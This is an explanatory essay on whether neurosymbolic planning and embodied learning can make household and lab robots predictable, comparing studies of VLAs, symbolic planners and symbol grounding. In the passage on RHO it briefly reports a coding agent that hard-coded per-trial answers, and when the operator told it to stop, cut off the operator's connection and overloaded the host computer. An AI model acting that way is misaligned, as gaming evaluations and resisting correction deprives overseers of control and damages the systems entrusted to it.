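# Would neurosymbolic AI and learning from robot experience make AI behaviour in the real world predictable?

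## The proposed cure, the objection and what "removing" open-endedness could mean

AI systems that do well in tests often fail in homes, on streets and in other open-ended environments, where the possible situations keep changing and nobody can list them all in advance. Engineers propose two remedies for robots, sometimes together. One is to combine neural networks, which learn from examples, with explicit symbols and rules in a neurosymbolic system. The other is to give the networks far more experience of physical action. Critics object that the world is too complex for any engineering to remove every failure. It is hard to judge who is right, partly because "removing" open-endedness can mean several quite different things.

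Suppose a robot clears the table after dinner and loads the dishwasher. Its makers have thought about plates, glasses, leftover food, a full rack and a chair in the way, and for weeks the robot does the job well. Then one evening somebody drops a hearing aid into an empty mug for safekeeping. The robot turns the mug upside down in the rack and starts the machine, and the wash destroys the hearing aid. The robot carried out each step as its makers intended, but they had never considered that somebody might keep things in a mug. They can add a check for objects in mugs, but that check won't stop the robot from washing a bowl that somebody has just glued and left on the table to dry.

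The hearing aid is made up, but robots with this job exist. Figure, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots and their control software, presents one in *Introducing Helix 02* that unloads and reloads a dishwasher in a single four-minute run. The job is harder in a stranger's kitchen. In October 2026 a MarketWatch reporter tried out two robots from Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up whose humanoid cleaners are largely controlled by remote human operators. According to Kurir's *Počelo je, snimci obilaze svet*, a Serbian account of the test, the robots vacuumed, dusted and mopped fairly well, but loading the dishwasher was much harder than one would expect.

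Some causes of failure lie outside the home, so a designer could study kitchens for years without listing them. When a reporter from MIT Technology Review booked a Tau cleaning, the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau's cofounder blamed the stalls on heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment (Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco*, 2026).

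### How the two remedies would handle the mug

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It is usually trained on examples paired with the desired answers, and an algorithm repeatedly changes the weights to bring the network's output closer to those answers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, explains it roughly this way in Flagship Pioneering's *Brittle, Greedy, Opaque, and Shallow*, a 2019 interview with him and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Deep learning is the same technique with many layers of connections between input and output.

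Symbolic reasoning starts from explicit statements, such as "the mug is on the table", and reaches a conclusion through a series of inferences. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, count many combinations of neural networks and symbolic reasoning as neurosymbolic, from networks with logical structure in their weights to networks that call a separate program for the reasoning. In a robot, that program is often a symbolic planner, which searches for a sequence of actions leading from a described state to a goal. The planner represents each action as an operator, which lists the action's preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and effects (what the action brings about). For loading a mug, the preconditions might be that the mug is on the table, the gripper is empty and the rack has room, and the effect would be that the mug is in the rack.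 A neural network can do the grounding, which means linking each symbol to data from the cameras and other sensors.

On the evening of the hearing aid, all those preconditions are true, and the grounding and the plan are both correct. But there is no precondition about the mug's contents, and neither recognising mugs more accurately nor searching longer for plans would add one.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, and it has no such list that could be incomplete. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes Helix, the company's control software, as a VLA. Developers improve VLAs through embodied learning, which means learning from data produced by acting physically in the world. The data may come from robots, from people wearing recording devices, or from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot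 remotely. What a VLA does with the mug depends on whether the recordings contained anything like an object in a mug, what the people in them did about it, and how far the network generalizes from that to hearing aids.

It may not carry over at all. A difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use is called a distribution shift. In the Flagship Pioneering interview, Marcus complains that a network learns which things tend to occur together, so its statistics become a poor guide once circumstances change. He gives the example of a network that played the video game Breakout very well but failed if someone moved the paddle up a few pixels.

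Homes constantly produce such shifts because of the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. Suppose a thousand independent kinds of oddity each turn up at dinner once in 10,000 evenings. The robot will then meet at least one of them about one evening in ten. Its residual failures are the ones it still handles badly after all its makers' training, rules and testing.

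### Open situations and open responses

The situations a robot meets and the range of things it may do in response can both be open-ended, and people often conflate the two.

Factories close both. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* describes a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where Figure's robots fetched sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. They handled more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, behind additional safety barriers. The robots had one task and one kind of object to handle, and no strangers walked through.

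In a home, a robot faces an open-ended range of situations. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* says a living room is hard because objects lie scattered unpredictably, furniture leaves narrow paths, and towels and pillows change shape in the hand. *π0.5* (2025), an announcement by the robot-model company Physical Intelligence, says the biggest challenge in robotics is performing even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects.

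The two remedies differ in the range of responses they allow. A VLA that controls every joint from the legs to the fingers can produce a practically unlimited range of movements, good and bad. A planner with twenty operators can produce long and novel sequences, but only from those twenty actions. This limit makes the robot easier to predict but also less able to do the right thing. If it has no operator for taking an object out of a mug, or for asking whose it is, a network that recognises the hearing aid perfectly is of little help.

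Engineers can also directly limit the situations a robot faces or the responses it can make, without making the robot more capable. Operating limits restrict the situations by stating where and under what conditions the system is allowed to work, for example by excluding stairs or rooms with small children. A runtime monitor restricts the responses. This separate component checks proposed actions during operation and can block or replace them.

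At Tau, a technician acts as such a monitor. If anything goes wrong, the technician can switch the robot into a safety mode in which it lies down on the floor, the company's chief executive, Alexander Koch, told CBS News in *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. Using one response for every emergency makes the robot's behaviour predictable, but not the consequences of that behaviour. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, warned in the same report that these machines are heavy and would be dangerous near a child or a baby. Lying down is a sound default in an empty hallway but a bad one next to a toddler.

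### Three readings of the claim

No remedy can stop new situations from arising in the world. If neurosymbolic systems or embodied learning "remove" open-endedness, they must remove some effect it has on the robot, and there are at least three effects they might remove.

The weakest claim, the coping claim, is that the robot does its task properly in most situations that are new to it. A trial in unfamiliar places tests this directly, provided that nobody has tuned the robot to them. Figure's test of a later model, Helix 2.5, is a good example. The company took the robot to 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had collected no data, and gave it toys, towels and bedding that were not in the training data for the three tasks. For each task, the company used one fixed version of the software in all the homes. A run counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task without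 any human intervention for safety, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026).

The robot completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent, according to Леви in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. Chance alone leaves that percentage uncertain by about five points either way, and by more if trials in the same home tended to succeed or fail together. The result therefore only narrowly supports "most", even for three chores. A study of this size samples the ordinary variety of homes and would probably not include anything as unusual as the hearing aid.

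The rate claim is stronger. It puts the robot's failure rate below a stated level, such as one run in a thousand, and the evidence for it has to be statistical. If a robot fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a failure rate of *p* or higher with 95 per cent confidence, that chance must be no more than 0.05, which requires *n* to be at least about 3/*p*. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. If Figure's robot had succeeded in all 420 of its trials, the result would have supported only the claim that its failure rate was below about 0.7 per cent.

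The calculation also assumes that the runs resemble later use and that the robot stays the same. The second assumption is hard for Tau to meet. The company had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings when Newsroom America described it in November 2026, and it uses the data from them to train later versions of its models. Each new version has its own failure rate, and good results from the old version are only indirect evidence of the new one's.

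Whether a low failure rate is acceptable also depends on how serious the failures are. Tau plans 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027. If one in a thousand fails, there will be about one failure a week, which may be fine if a tap is left dripping but intolerable if someone is injured.

The no-surprise claim, that no unforeseen failure remains, is the strongest. A single ruined hearing aid would refute it. Proving it would take an argument that covers every possible situation, because however many evenings go well, the next may bring something new.

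Formal verification offers roughly that kind of argument. Chiatti and colleagues place the assurances a system can offer on a scale. At one end are networks trained without any requirements, which have to be checked from outside. At the other are networks whose architecture enforces a requirement, such as never entering a state judged unsafe. Somebody still has to write the requirement. It need not mention hearing aids, since a general rule such as "wash nothing that has not been identified as washable" would cover them. But that rule depends on correct identification, which a network has to do from camera images, in a kitchen that may be new to it.

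A robot could meet the no-surprise claim without meeting the coping claim. The no-surprise claim allows any number of failures as long as somebody foresaw them, so a robot that halted at every unfamiliar object could satisfy it while leaving most tables uncleared. The claims also involve different kinds of predictability. A proven failure rate lets an insurer estimate how many mugs the robot will mishandle in a year, but it doesn't let the owner predict which ones, or how.

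### Who holds what

Marcus, Brooks and three colleagues made a clear public case for hybrid AI in robots when they launched Robust.AI in June 2019. Axios' *Teaching bots how the world works* reported Marcus's argument that deep learning could not do the job on its own and that an ever-changing world needed robots able to think for themselves. *Robust AI building common sense toolbox for robots* (Crowe, 2019) reported that the company wanted to build a general-purpose "cognitive engine" that would combine deep learning with symbolic AI and help robots make decisions in what Marcus called "open-ended environments".

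Henrik Christensen, another of the founders, gave Crowe an example of what the symbolic half would add. If a network can't tell whether an object in a living room is a bed or a couch, the system can use the room to infer that it is probably a couch. Common-sense defaults like this help in typical cases but mislead in unusual ones. A mug left on the table after dinner usually needs washing, but a robot that acts on that assumption ruins the hearing aid. Christensen himself expected robots to reach homes much later than construction, delivery or manufacturing.

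The founders promised a form of the coping claim. Announcing the company's later funding, Marcus spoke of robots that could operate in complex environments "previously out of reach", according to Robotics and Automation News' *Robust AI raises $22.5 million to build ‘world’s first’ industrial-grade cognitive engine*. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) likewise proposed a hybrid built on knowledge and reasoning as the basis for a "more robust" AI than was then possible, which is a comparison and sets no limit on failures. By 2026 he had new experimental support for hybrids, but in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* he still describes the approach as a stronger starting point and "not a panacea", and points out that the successful system had been purpose-built for its task.

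Companies that build robot models rely mainly on data instead. Figure's *Introducing Index* presents a vast collection of videos of people doing chores and other work, under the heading "Generalization is a Data Problem". Figure reasons that every new contributor brings an unseen environment, unfamiliar objects and personal habits, a long tail that would be nearly impossible to define in advance. The idea is to record enough of the world for the network to learn this variety without anyone having to list it. This too is an argument for coping with open-endedness, and Market Business News notes that Figure accepts that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

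Predictions of when robots will cope with the real world vary widely. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it was a few years away, while Brooks thought the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* quotes both.

None of these people or companies asserts the no-surprise claim in the statements above. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith object that the complexity of the world sets limits which engineering cannot overcome. If they are right that some failure always remains, the no-surprise claim is false, but a robot could still cope with most new kitchens. It is harder to say whether complexity also prevents anyone from establishing a low failure rate and keeping it low as the world changes.

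## How a robot combines symbolic planning with learned skills, and what it gains

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the clearest recent tests of the neurosymbolic remedy. It compares a VLA with a symbolic planner that directs learned skills, using each to control a simulated robot arm attempting the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a tower of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg for temporary storage and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The simulation used numbered blocks instead of discs and three marked areas instead of pegs, which made grasping easier.

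The puzzle is far simpler than a manipulation task in a stranger's kitchen, because everything that matters is on the table and the rules fit in one sentence. That simplicity lets us follow every step from camera image to movement and look for the source of the hybrid's advantage.

### From camera image to movement

Two cameras supply the images, one fixed and one on the robot's wrist. A neural network draws a box around each block in both images, and a second learned model uses the boxes to estimate the block's 3D position.

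A symbolic planner can't do much with coordinates, so the system needs grounding, which turns positions into statements such as "block 1 is on block 2". A short program could do this geometrically, for example by counting one block as "on" another when it sits directly above it and touches it. In Duggan and colleagues' system, a person does much of this work by specifying the starting arrangement and the goal, which the software translates into the planner's language. The system uses the camera estimates later, when the arm has to move. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the robot could work out the symbolic situation for itself.

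A planning task has five parts: objects, predicates, operators, a start and a goal. Here the objects are blocks 1, 2 and 3, from smallest to largest, and the left, middle and right areas. Predicates are templates for statements about objects. The puzzle needs three: on(x, y), larger(x, y) and clear(x), which means that nothing lies on x. A state is the set of all statements true at one moment. At the start, block 1 is on block 2, block 2 is on block 3 and block 3 is on the left area, while block 1 and the other two areas are clear. The goal is the same tower on the right area.

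A single operator covers every move in the game. With readable names, it looks like this:

```
MOVE(block, from, to)
  preconditions:  on(block, from)   clear(block)
                  clear(to)         larger(to, block)
  removes:        on(block, from)   clear(to)
  adds:           on(block, to)     clear(from)
```

If all the preconditions are in the current state, the planner computes the next state by deleting the statements under "removes" and inserting those under "adds". For example, MOVE(block 1, block 2, right) is legal because block 1 is on block 2, nothing lies on block 1, the right area is clear, and areas count as larger than any block. After the move, block 1 is on the right area and block 2 is clear. Moving block 3 next would be illegal because clear(block 3) is not in the state.

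Metric-FF, an established planning program, then searches for a plan. The shortest solution for *n* blocks has 2^*n* − 1 moves, so three blocks take 7 moves and four take 15. To add a fourth block, the user includes it in the list of objects and describes the new start and goal. The same operator applies, so the system doesn't have to be taught anything new.

The plan specifies which block goes where, but not how the arm should move, so each operator has a learned skill attached to it. The method comes from *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (Lorang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which splits MOVE into four shorter steps: reach for the block, grip it, carry it to its destination and let go. Each step has its own small neural network, called a diffusion policy. During training, the software adds random noise to demonstrated movements and the network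 learns to remove it. In use, the network starts from noise and refines it into a movement. Another learned function determines when the step is finished and the next one can begin.

Before any of these networks runs, a filter discards every object whose state the operator doesn't change and expresses the positions of the rest relative to the gripper. When the robot moves block 1 to the right area, the network receives only the positions of the block and that area. Its input therefore looks much the same on the first move of a game as on the fifteenth, which helps explain how it can learn from so few examples. The filter would also hide from the network a hand or a cup that got in the way.

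### Learning the operators from demonstrations

Engineers have traditionally written operators by hand, which is slow and has to be redone for each new domain. Lorang and colleagues derive them from demonstrations. Each demonstration shows one skill carried out once, with a picture of the scene before and after. A person then labels the skill, for example as MOVE, and says which pictures show the same situation. Neither task requires knowledge of planning.

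The result is a graph in which every point is a situation and every arrow is a skill that leads from one situation to another. With three discs and three pegs there are 27 legal situations, since each disc can be on any peg and the size rule fixes the order on each peg. The software merges equivalent points, then passes the graph to an answer set solver, a program that searches for solutions to a list of logical constraints. The solver looks for the simplest set of predicates and operators that would generate exactly this graph.

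Without being told, the system infers that large blocks may not go on small ones. The graph has no arrows for such moves, and the solver needs something like "larger" to account for their absence. If a legal move were missing only because nobody had demonstrated it, the solver could mistake the gap for a rule. Lorang and colleagues assume complete and error-free graphs, though they point to earlier work in which the solver coped well with missing or faulty parts.

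The method produces predicates without descriptive names. For the Tower of Hanoi, the solver used a single predicate, p1, for both "on" and "clear", by treating an uncovered object as one that lies on itself. Someone who knows the puzzle has to work out afterwards what the symbols mean. The method can learn more than spatial relations. In a simulated kitchen, it produced an operator for waiting. The operator's preconditions are that the stove is on, the pot is on the stove and the food is in the pot, and its effect is that the food is cooked.

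That kitchen contained five objects, and finding its operators took roughly a day of computing, while finding those for a simple assembly task took almost no time. New kinds of action or object, such as screwing or a screwdriver, require more demonstrations and matching of pictures. Somebody therefore still has to decide what the robot's world contains, even though an expert no longer has to supply the operators.

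In Lorang and colleagues' simulations, purely neural imitation learners could not solve the Tower of Hanoi even after 500 demonstrations of the full task. The hybrid of symbolic planning and learned skills failed only when a skill did not produce its expected effect, never because the plan was wrong.

### The comparison with a VLA

Duggan and colleagues compared this method with π0, a VLA that Physical Intelligence published in 2024, before π0.5. They fine-tuned two versions of π0 (continued its training on data for the new task). The end-to-end version always received the same command, "Play Towers of Hanoi". The planner-guided version received short commands such as "Pick the blue block", in the order of a correct and optimal plan, and got each new command only after completing the previous one.

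Both VLA versions trained on 300 episodes from a scripted robot. Half were complete games with three of four available blocks, and half began from random legal positions. The neurosymbolic system had 50 demonstrations of single stacking moves and never saw a full game. Comparing these numbers slightly overstates the difference in data, because the neurosymbolic system also received a graph of which arrangements can follow which. The solver extracts the rules from this graph, and the VLAs had no equivalent.

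In games with three blocks, the neurosymbolic system solved 95 per cent and the end-to-end VLA solved 34 per cent. None of the systems had trained on games with four blocks, of which the neurosymbolic system solved 78 per cent and the end-to-end VLA solved none. The planner-guided VLA finished no games of either size.

Training the neurosymbolic system took 34 minutes and 0.85 megajoules of energy (about a quarter of a kilowatt-hour). Fine-tuning the end-to-end VLA took more than 40 hours and 68.5 megajoules (about 19 kilowatt-hours), or about 80 times as much energy. The comparison leaves out the much larger resources that π0's developers had already used to create it, which can be spread over many uses.

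The two systems differ less in the energy they use in operation. Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* puts the hybrid's consumption in operation at 5 per cent of the VLA's. The measurements in the paper itself give about 8 per cent for a single move and 10 per cent for a three-block game.

### How much of the gap comes from slips

The hybrid was also better at the simplest task the researchers measured, picking up one block and putting it down in the right place. It succeeded 99 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the end-to-end VLA and 59.6 per cent for the planner-guided VLA. A gap of 12 points on one move can become much larger over a whole game. If each move succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a game of *n* moves succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. Duggan and colleagues do not make this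 calculation, but the "computed" rows in the table apply it to their figures, assuming that every system has a perfect plan and fails only in carrying out a move.

| | Neurosymbolic system | End-to-end VLA | Planner-guided VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move, measured | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks (7 moves), computed | 93% | 38% | 3% |
| Three blocks, measured | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks (15 moves), computed | 86% | 12% | below 0.1% |
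| Four blocks, measured | 78% | 0% | 0% |

For three blocks, the computed gap between the neurosymbolic system and the end-to-end VLA is 55 points, and the measured gap is 61. Physical slips alone are frequent enough to account for most of the difference, even if both systems planned equally well. Duggan and colleagues, who observed the robot's behaviour, also attribute the VLA's failures mainly to "low-level execution errors". They report that it often retried a missed grasp but repeatedly failed to reach the right position.

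The close match is partly luck. If every move had the same 87% chance of success, only about half of the games that got through the first two moves would have gone on to succeed (0.87^5 is 0.50). But the end-to-end VLA usually finished once it was past that point, and many of its failures came right at that point, so its slips were concentrated in one part of the game.

It is also unclear how many attempts the percentages are based on. Duggan and colleagues state that they averaged all values over 50 evaluation episodes, which would make every success rate a multiple of two per cent. The results of 34 and 78 per cent fit, as 17 and 39 games, but 99, 95, 87 and 59.6 per cent do not. The first three of these could come from 100 attempts, and 59.6 per cent could come from, for example, 149 successes in 250. The gap of 61 points would remain under any plausible count, but the calculation for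 three blocks is less reliable. If the 87 per cent came from about 50 attempts, the true rate could lie anywhere between roughly 75 and 94 per cent, and the computed result for three blocks anywhere between 13 and 63 per cent.

Slips do not explain why the end-to-end VLA lost all 50 games with four blocks. At the computed success rate of 12 per cent, the chance of losing 50 in a row is about one in 700. The VLA also completed only 2.5 per cent of the task on average, too little for the losses to have come from accumulated fumbles. The correct first move is to put the smallest block on the right area with three blocks, but in the middle with four. In the four-block games the VLA put it on the right, and appeared to be replaying the three-block game.

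Marcus sees the experiment as a robotic counterpart to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper from Apple in which language models solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles with few discs but failed on larger ones. The VLAs succeeded only 34 per cent of the time on the smallest version, which doesn't fit his claim that they too work fine on small versions, and the researchers trace those failures to the arm's movements. The four-block result fits his reading better, because the network failed to carry a solution over to a bigger problem. But that was a hard test for a network that had not been given the rules or trained on a four-block game, whereas the planner had an operator that holds for any number of blocks.

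The planner-guided VLA complicates the argument for planners, because it had a correct plan in every game and won none. It failed at single moves so often that its zero successes on three blocks are unsurprising, but it is harder to explain why it was so much worse at single moves than the end-to-end version. Duggan and colleagues had not expected this. They suggest that the variety of examples behind each type of command may have made its movements less precise, while the end-to-end version partly memorised one long sequence. On four blocks, the planner-guided version also tended to carry the first block to the right-hand area, although the command named the middle. In the few cases where the block ended up in the middle, the gripper had accidentally dropped it there on the way.

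A correct plan doesn't help a robot whose skills don't respond to it, so the hybrid's advantage can't all be due to its planner. Its skills had simpler tasks, because each covered one short step and received only the relevant positions, measured from the gripper. The experiment changed the planner and the skills together. Testing the hybrid's skills with a neural planner would have separated the effects of the two changes.

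Duggan and colleagues tested such planners on paper by showing three general-purpose models pictures of the start and the goal, explaining the rules and asking for a plan. GPT-5 gave an optimal plan in 84 per cent of cases and an invalid one in the rest, taking about a minute each time. Two small open models produced no valid plans. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may well do better. A symbolic planner's plan always follows the rules if the operators and the description of the start are right.

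This result also may not generalise far because it concerns one puzzle with explicit rules, the kind of task that suits a planner best, and a VLA that was already old when the paper appeared. The researchers also kept a default setting in π0's training software that is meant for a different format of movement data. They report that switching it off did not change the overall pattern, but give no figures.

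### Other ways to divide the work

A plan can steer a VLA if training prepares the network to follow it. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this without search. A rule-based parser splits the instruction into steps, using a list of seven actions: pick, place, open, close, turn on, turn off and push. "Put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it" becomes three steps, and the VLA receives the full instruction together with the current step. Half of its training examples also pair an instruction with a step, so a network that has practised picking up bowls in one task can use that skill in another.

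The system moves on to the next step only when a learned classifier classifies the current step as complete and a fixed rule about the gripper is satisfied. For a pick, the rule is that the gripper has received the command to close and its fingers are still some distance apart, so there must be something between them. With this rule, 68 per cent of the transitions were soon followed by the real event they were supposed to mark, compared with 23 per cent without it. The rule doesn't use images, so it would also be satisfied if the gripper picked up the wrong object.

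This system uses less symbolic reasoning than the Tower of Hanoi system. Its parser follows the wording of the instruction and has no operators with effects, so it can't infer that a closed drawer must be opened first if the instruction doesn't mention it. The network has to handle such unstated steps.

Zhu and colleagues tested their system and the VLA it was built on with a real arm, running each through ten tasks ten times. The VLA succeeded in 40 per cent of trials and their system in 60 per cent. With 100 trials each, this difference is unlikely to be chance. Oddly, the gain was 20 points in every category, including tasks that consisted only of picking something up. According to their own proof, the system runs exactly like the underlying VLA when the plan has only one step. If so, the improvement on the picking-up tasks must come from the different training, not from following a plan.

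In simulation, on a set of long tasks with five demonstrations each, the full system scored 40.6 per cent. It still scored 38.0 per cent without the parser and the step-tracking during operation, but fell to zero without the training on individual steps. That zero should be treated with caution, because the plain VLA's results varied widely between training runs. Over three runs, the plain VLA averaged 29.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 25.6 points, while the full system averaged 45.3 per cent with a standard deviation of 9.6 points.

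A plan can be passed to a VLA through images as well as words. Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, use a graph of task steps to choose the next subgoal, and draw a coloured ring in the camera image to mark the relevant place. In a small trial on a real robot, π0.5 put instruments into the correct one of two containers in ten out of ten attempts with the ring. Without the ring, the instruction mentioned only a "highlighted" destination, and the robot chose correctly in five out of ten attempts. Chavan and colleagues have not shown that the ring can direct the robot to places it hasn't practised, nor have they tested the graph and the VLA as a complete system.

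A more radical option is to do without a VLA and let an AI system write the robot's control program. In *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) writes Python files that call neural networks for seeing and grasping, and ordinary routines for moving. The agent runs its program on a simulated robot, studies what went wrong and revises it. The software keeps versions that do best on at least some of the test cases, and the cycle of testing and revision can repeat for hundreds of rounds. The software then selects the version with the best average score, which controls the robot without a language model.

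On seven simulated tasks, the best program succeeded in 70.0 per cent of 700 trials. It wiped up a spill in every trial and stacked cubes in 98 of 100, but fitted a nut onto its peg in only 1 of 100. A second program was tested on tasks where the positions of objects or the instructions had changed after training. It succeeded in 45.0 per cent of trials, compared with 12.83 per cent for π0.5 and none for OpenVLA, an older open model.

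Engineers can read such a program, which should help them predict what the robot will do. For instance, one check that the agent added lets the robot attempt a grasp only if its arm can reach both the object and the position it will lift the object to. Elmaaroufi and colleagues expect their programs to work on real robots after some retuning, but all their results come from simulation. The agent that wrote the program was also less predictable than the program itself. In an early run, the researchers told the agent to stop writing answers for individual trials into the program, and it responded by cutting off the operator's connection and overloading the host computer. They have since isolated the agent from the systems that run and score the tests.

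If slips are the main problem, a hybrid can also target them directly. *SkipVLA* (Agrawal, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) leaves the decisions to a VLA but uses a classical motion planner for part of the movement. A motion planner computes a collision-free path for the arm and, unlike a symbolic planner, does not decide what to do. It moves the gripper through free space to a point above the target, and the VLA then performs the grasp or release.

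Their reasoning refines the simple calculation above. A network that imitates demonstrations makes few errors as long as it stays in situations like those demonstrated. A small error takes it into less familiar situations, where it makes more errors. In the standard analysis, the upper limit on the total error grows with the square of the number of steps. The motion planner keeps the learned stretches short and starts each one from a familiar position.

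In simulation, this raised a small VLA's success rate on ten tasks from 39 per cent to between 77 and 82 per cent, depending on the motion planner. π0.5 was already at 99 per cent, which left little room for improvement. On a real arm, π0.5 stacked three blocks in 17 of 20 attempts instead of 14, and another VLA in 11 instead of 9. These differences are too small to rule out chance. Across all three real tasks and both VLAs, successes rose from 97 to 107 out of 120 attempts, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The speedup is clearer, at up to two and a half times. So far the method handles only picking and placing, because it uses the opening or closing of the gripper as the signal to switch.

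The contribution of symbolic planning is clearest in simulations where objects cannot slip from the robot's grasp. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) used two simulated households in which an action such as opening the fridge is a single command. Their system has to build its own description of the starting state. A model that processes images and text explores the rooms and proposes facts, such as that the apple is in the fridge. The software accepts a fact about an object's location only if several viewpoints or a successful interaction support it.

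In the second phase, a language model composes a plan from these facts. At every word, the software allows only continuations that can lead to an action whose preconditions hold, and a search procedure compares complete plans by how close they come to the goal. The system completed between 90 and 99.5 per cent of tasks, depending on the size of the model. When the largest of these models instead chose one action at a time from the camera image, it completed 62.5 per cent in one household and 26.9 per cent in the other. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, used the same way, completed 91.0 per cent in the first household but only 50.8 per cent in the second.

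Albinhassan and colleagues then varied the planning method while keeping the starting facts the same, which the Tower of Hanoi study did not do. In the harder household, blocking illegal actions alone solved 32.3 per cent of the tasks and search alone solved 29.2 per cent, but the two together solved 95.5 per cent. A legal sequence of actions can still fail to complete the task, and a search is inefficient if most of the sequences it tests are impossible.

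Every plan from this system is executable, but only according to the system's own description of the household. The plan is also guaranteed to be executable in the simulator if the operators are correct and the starting facts are true. Most of the remaining failures came from errors in the starting facts. For example, the model could miss a fork that blended into the tabletop unless the camera came close, and the planner then had to work from a description without the fork.

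## Where symbols lose contact with the world

The fork that blended into the tabletop is a simple example of how a planner's description of the world can be wrong or incomplete. The hearing aid in the mug shows four ways this can happen. Perception may label the mug "empty" because the hearing aid is hard to see in poor light. The planner's vocabulary may have no symbol for the contents of a mug. The operator for washing may lack a precondition that its author never thought of. Or the planner may keep treating a statement as true after the robot's own action has made it false. In all four cases, the planner reasons correctly from its description, but the dishwasher still ruins the hearing aid.

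### Wrong symbols and missing symbols

*The Symbol Grounding Problem*, by the psychologist Harnad (1990), is the classic account of how symbols relate to things. A symbol system handles its tokens only by their shape, so a program can derive "the mug is in the rack" without any link between the token "mug" and actual mugs. The people who read the output supply the meaning. Harnad compares this to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more unknown characters.

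*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad aimed this criticism only at symbolic AI and hoped that a hybrid with neural networks would solve the problem. In his proposal, the senses first copy the shapes that objects project onto them, and these copies are enough to judge whether two things look alike. A learned filter then keeps only the features that distinguish members of a category from anything they could be confused with. The name of the category becomes an elementary symbol, and longer descriptions combine such names.

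A robot with cameras and a trained object detector has roughly this arrangement. But the features it needs depend on what it has to tell apart, and nobody can list all the possibilities in an open-ended world. Features that separate mugs from bowls work well until the robot has to separate empty mugs from mugs with something small at the bottom.

A better detector makes fewer labelling errors, but it can't add a symbol that the planner's vocabulary lacks. Suppose that vocabulary covers only where each dish is and whether anything lies on top of it. Even if the network's internal activity differs between an empty mug and one with a hearing aid in it, the difference is lost when the software translates the image into symbols.

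Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, measured how much wrong labels worsen the answers of a hybrid system whose reasoning is exact. A vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and answers in text, identified the objects in a picture. A logical circuit that the researchers had compiled from the task's rules then computed the answer. The three tasks were adding two handwritten numbers, deciding whether a row of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, and checking whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour. The pictures contained three, five or seven digits or objects, while the rules stayed the same.

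For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same network to give the answers directly, using only the smallest pictures. It scored 80 per cent on small additions and almost 100 per cent on the other two tasks. On the largest pictures it scored 1, 52 and 58 per cent, while the hybrid scored 52, 60 and 92 per cent. Guessing would get about half of the odd-or-even questions right.

In the addition task, the hybrid was almost exactly as accurate as its perception. With seven digits, both were 52.06 per cent accurate. The circuit introduced no errors, but it could not correct misread digits. Larger vision-language models read the pictures better, as did the original model after training on recognition alone, but that training improved accuracy on seven-digit additions by only one percentage point.

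### Right answers from wrong symbols

In the other two tasks, the hybrid's answers were right more often than its labels. With seven shapes, it identified the objects correctly in 62.4 per cent of pictures but answered correctly in 92.2 per cent. The circuit never errs when the labels are right, so in about 30 per cent of pictures the hybrid must have reached the right answer from at least one wrong label. Chen and colleagues don't do this subtraction, and it assumes that they counted a picture as correctly identified only if every object in it was, which the results for addition suggest. A wrong label is much less likely to change a yes-or-no answer than a sum.

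Nobody had trained the network in that experiment through the rules, but developers of hybrids often do, because the right final answer is usually easier to obtain than a correct label for every object in every image. The network labels the objects, the rules turn the labels into an answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the network only if the answer is wrong. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can produce a reasoning shortcut, in which the system satisfies the rules and gives the right answers but has learned the wrong concepts.

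Their smallest example has two training sums in handwritten digits, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network reads each digit separately, and a fixed rule adds the results. The network could read 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, and the first sum would still be 9. It could also read 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and the second sum would still be 5. The training error would then be zero, so training would not correct the misreadings. But given 4 + 2, the system would compute 3 + 4 and answer 7 instead of 6.

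This shortcut would no longer work if the training set also included each digit added to itself, because the network would have to read 2 as 2 to get 2 + 2 = 4. But some rules allow shortcuts even when the training set covers every possible combination.

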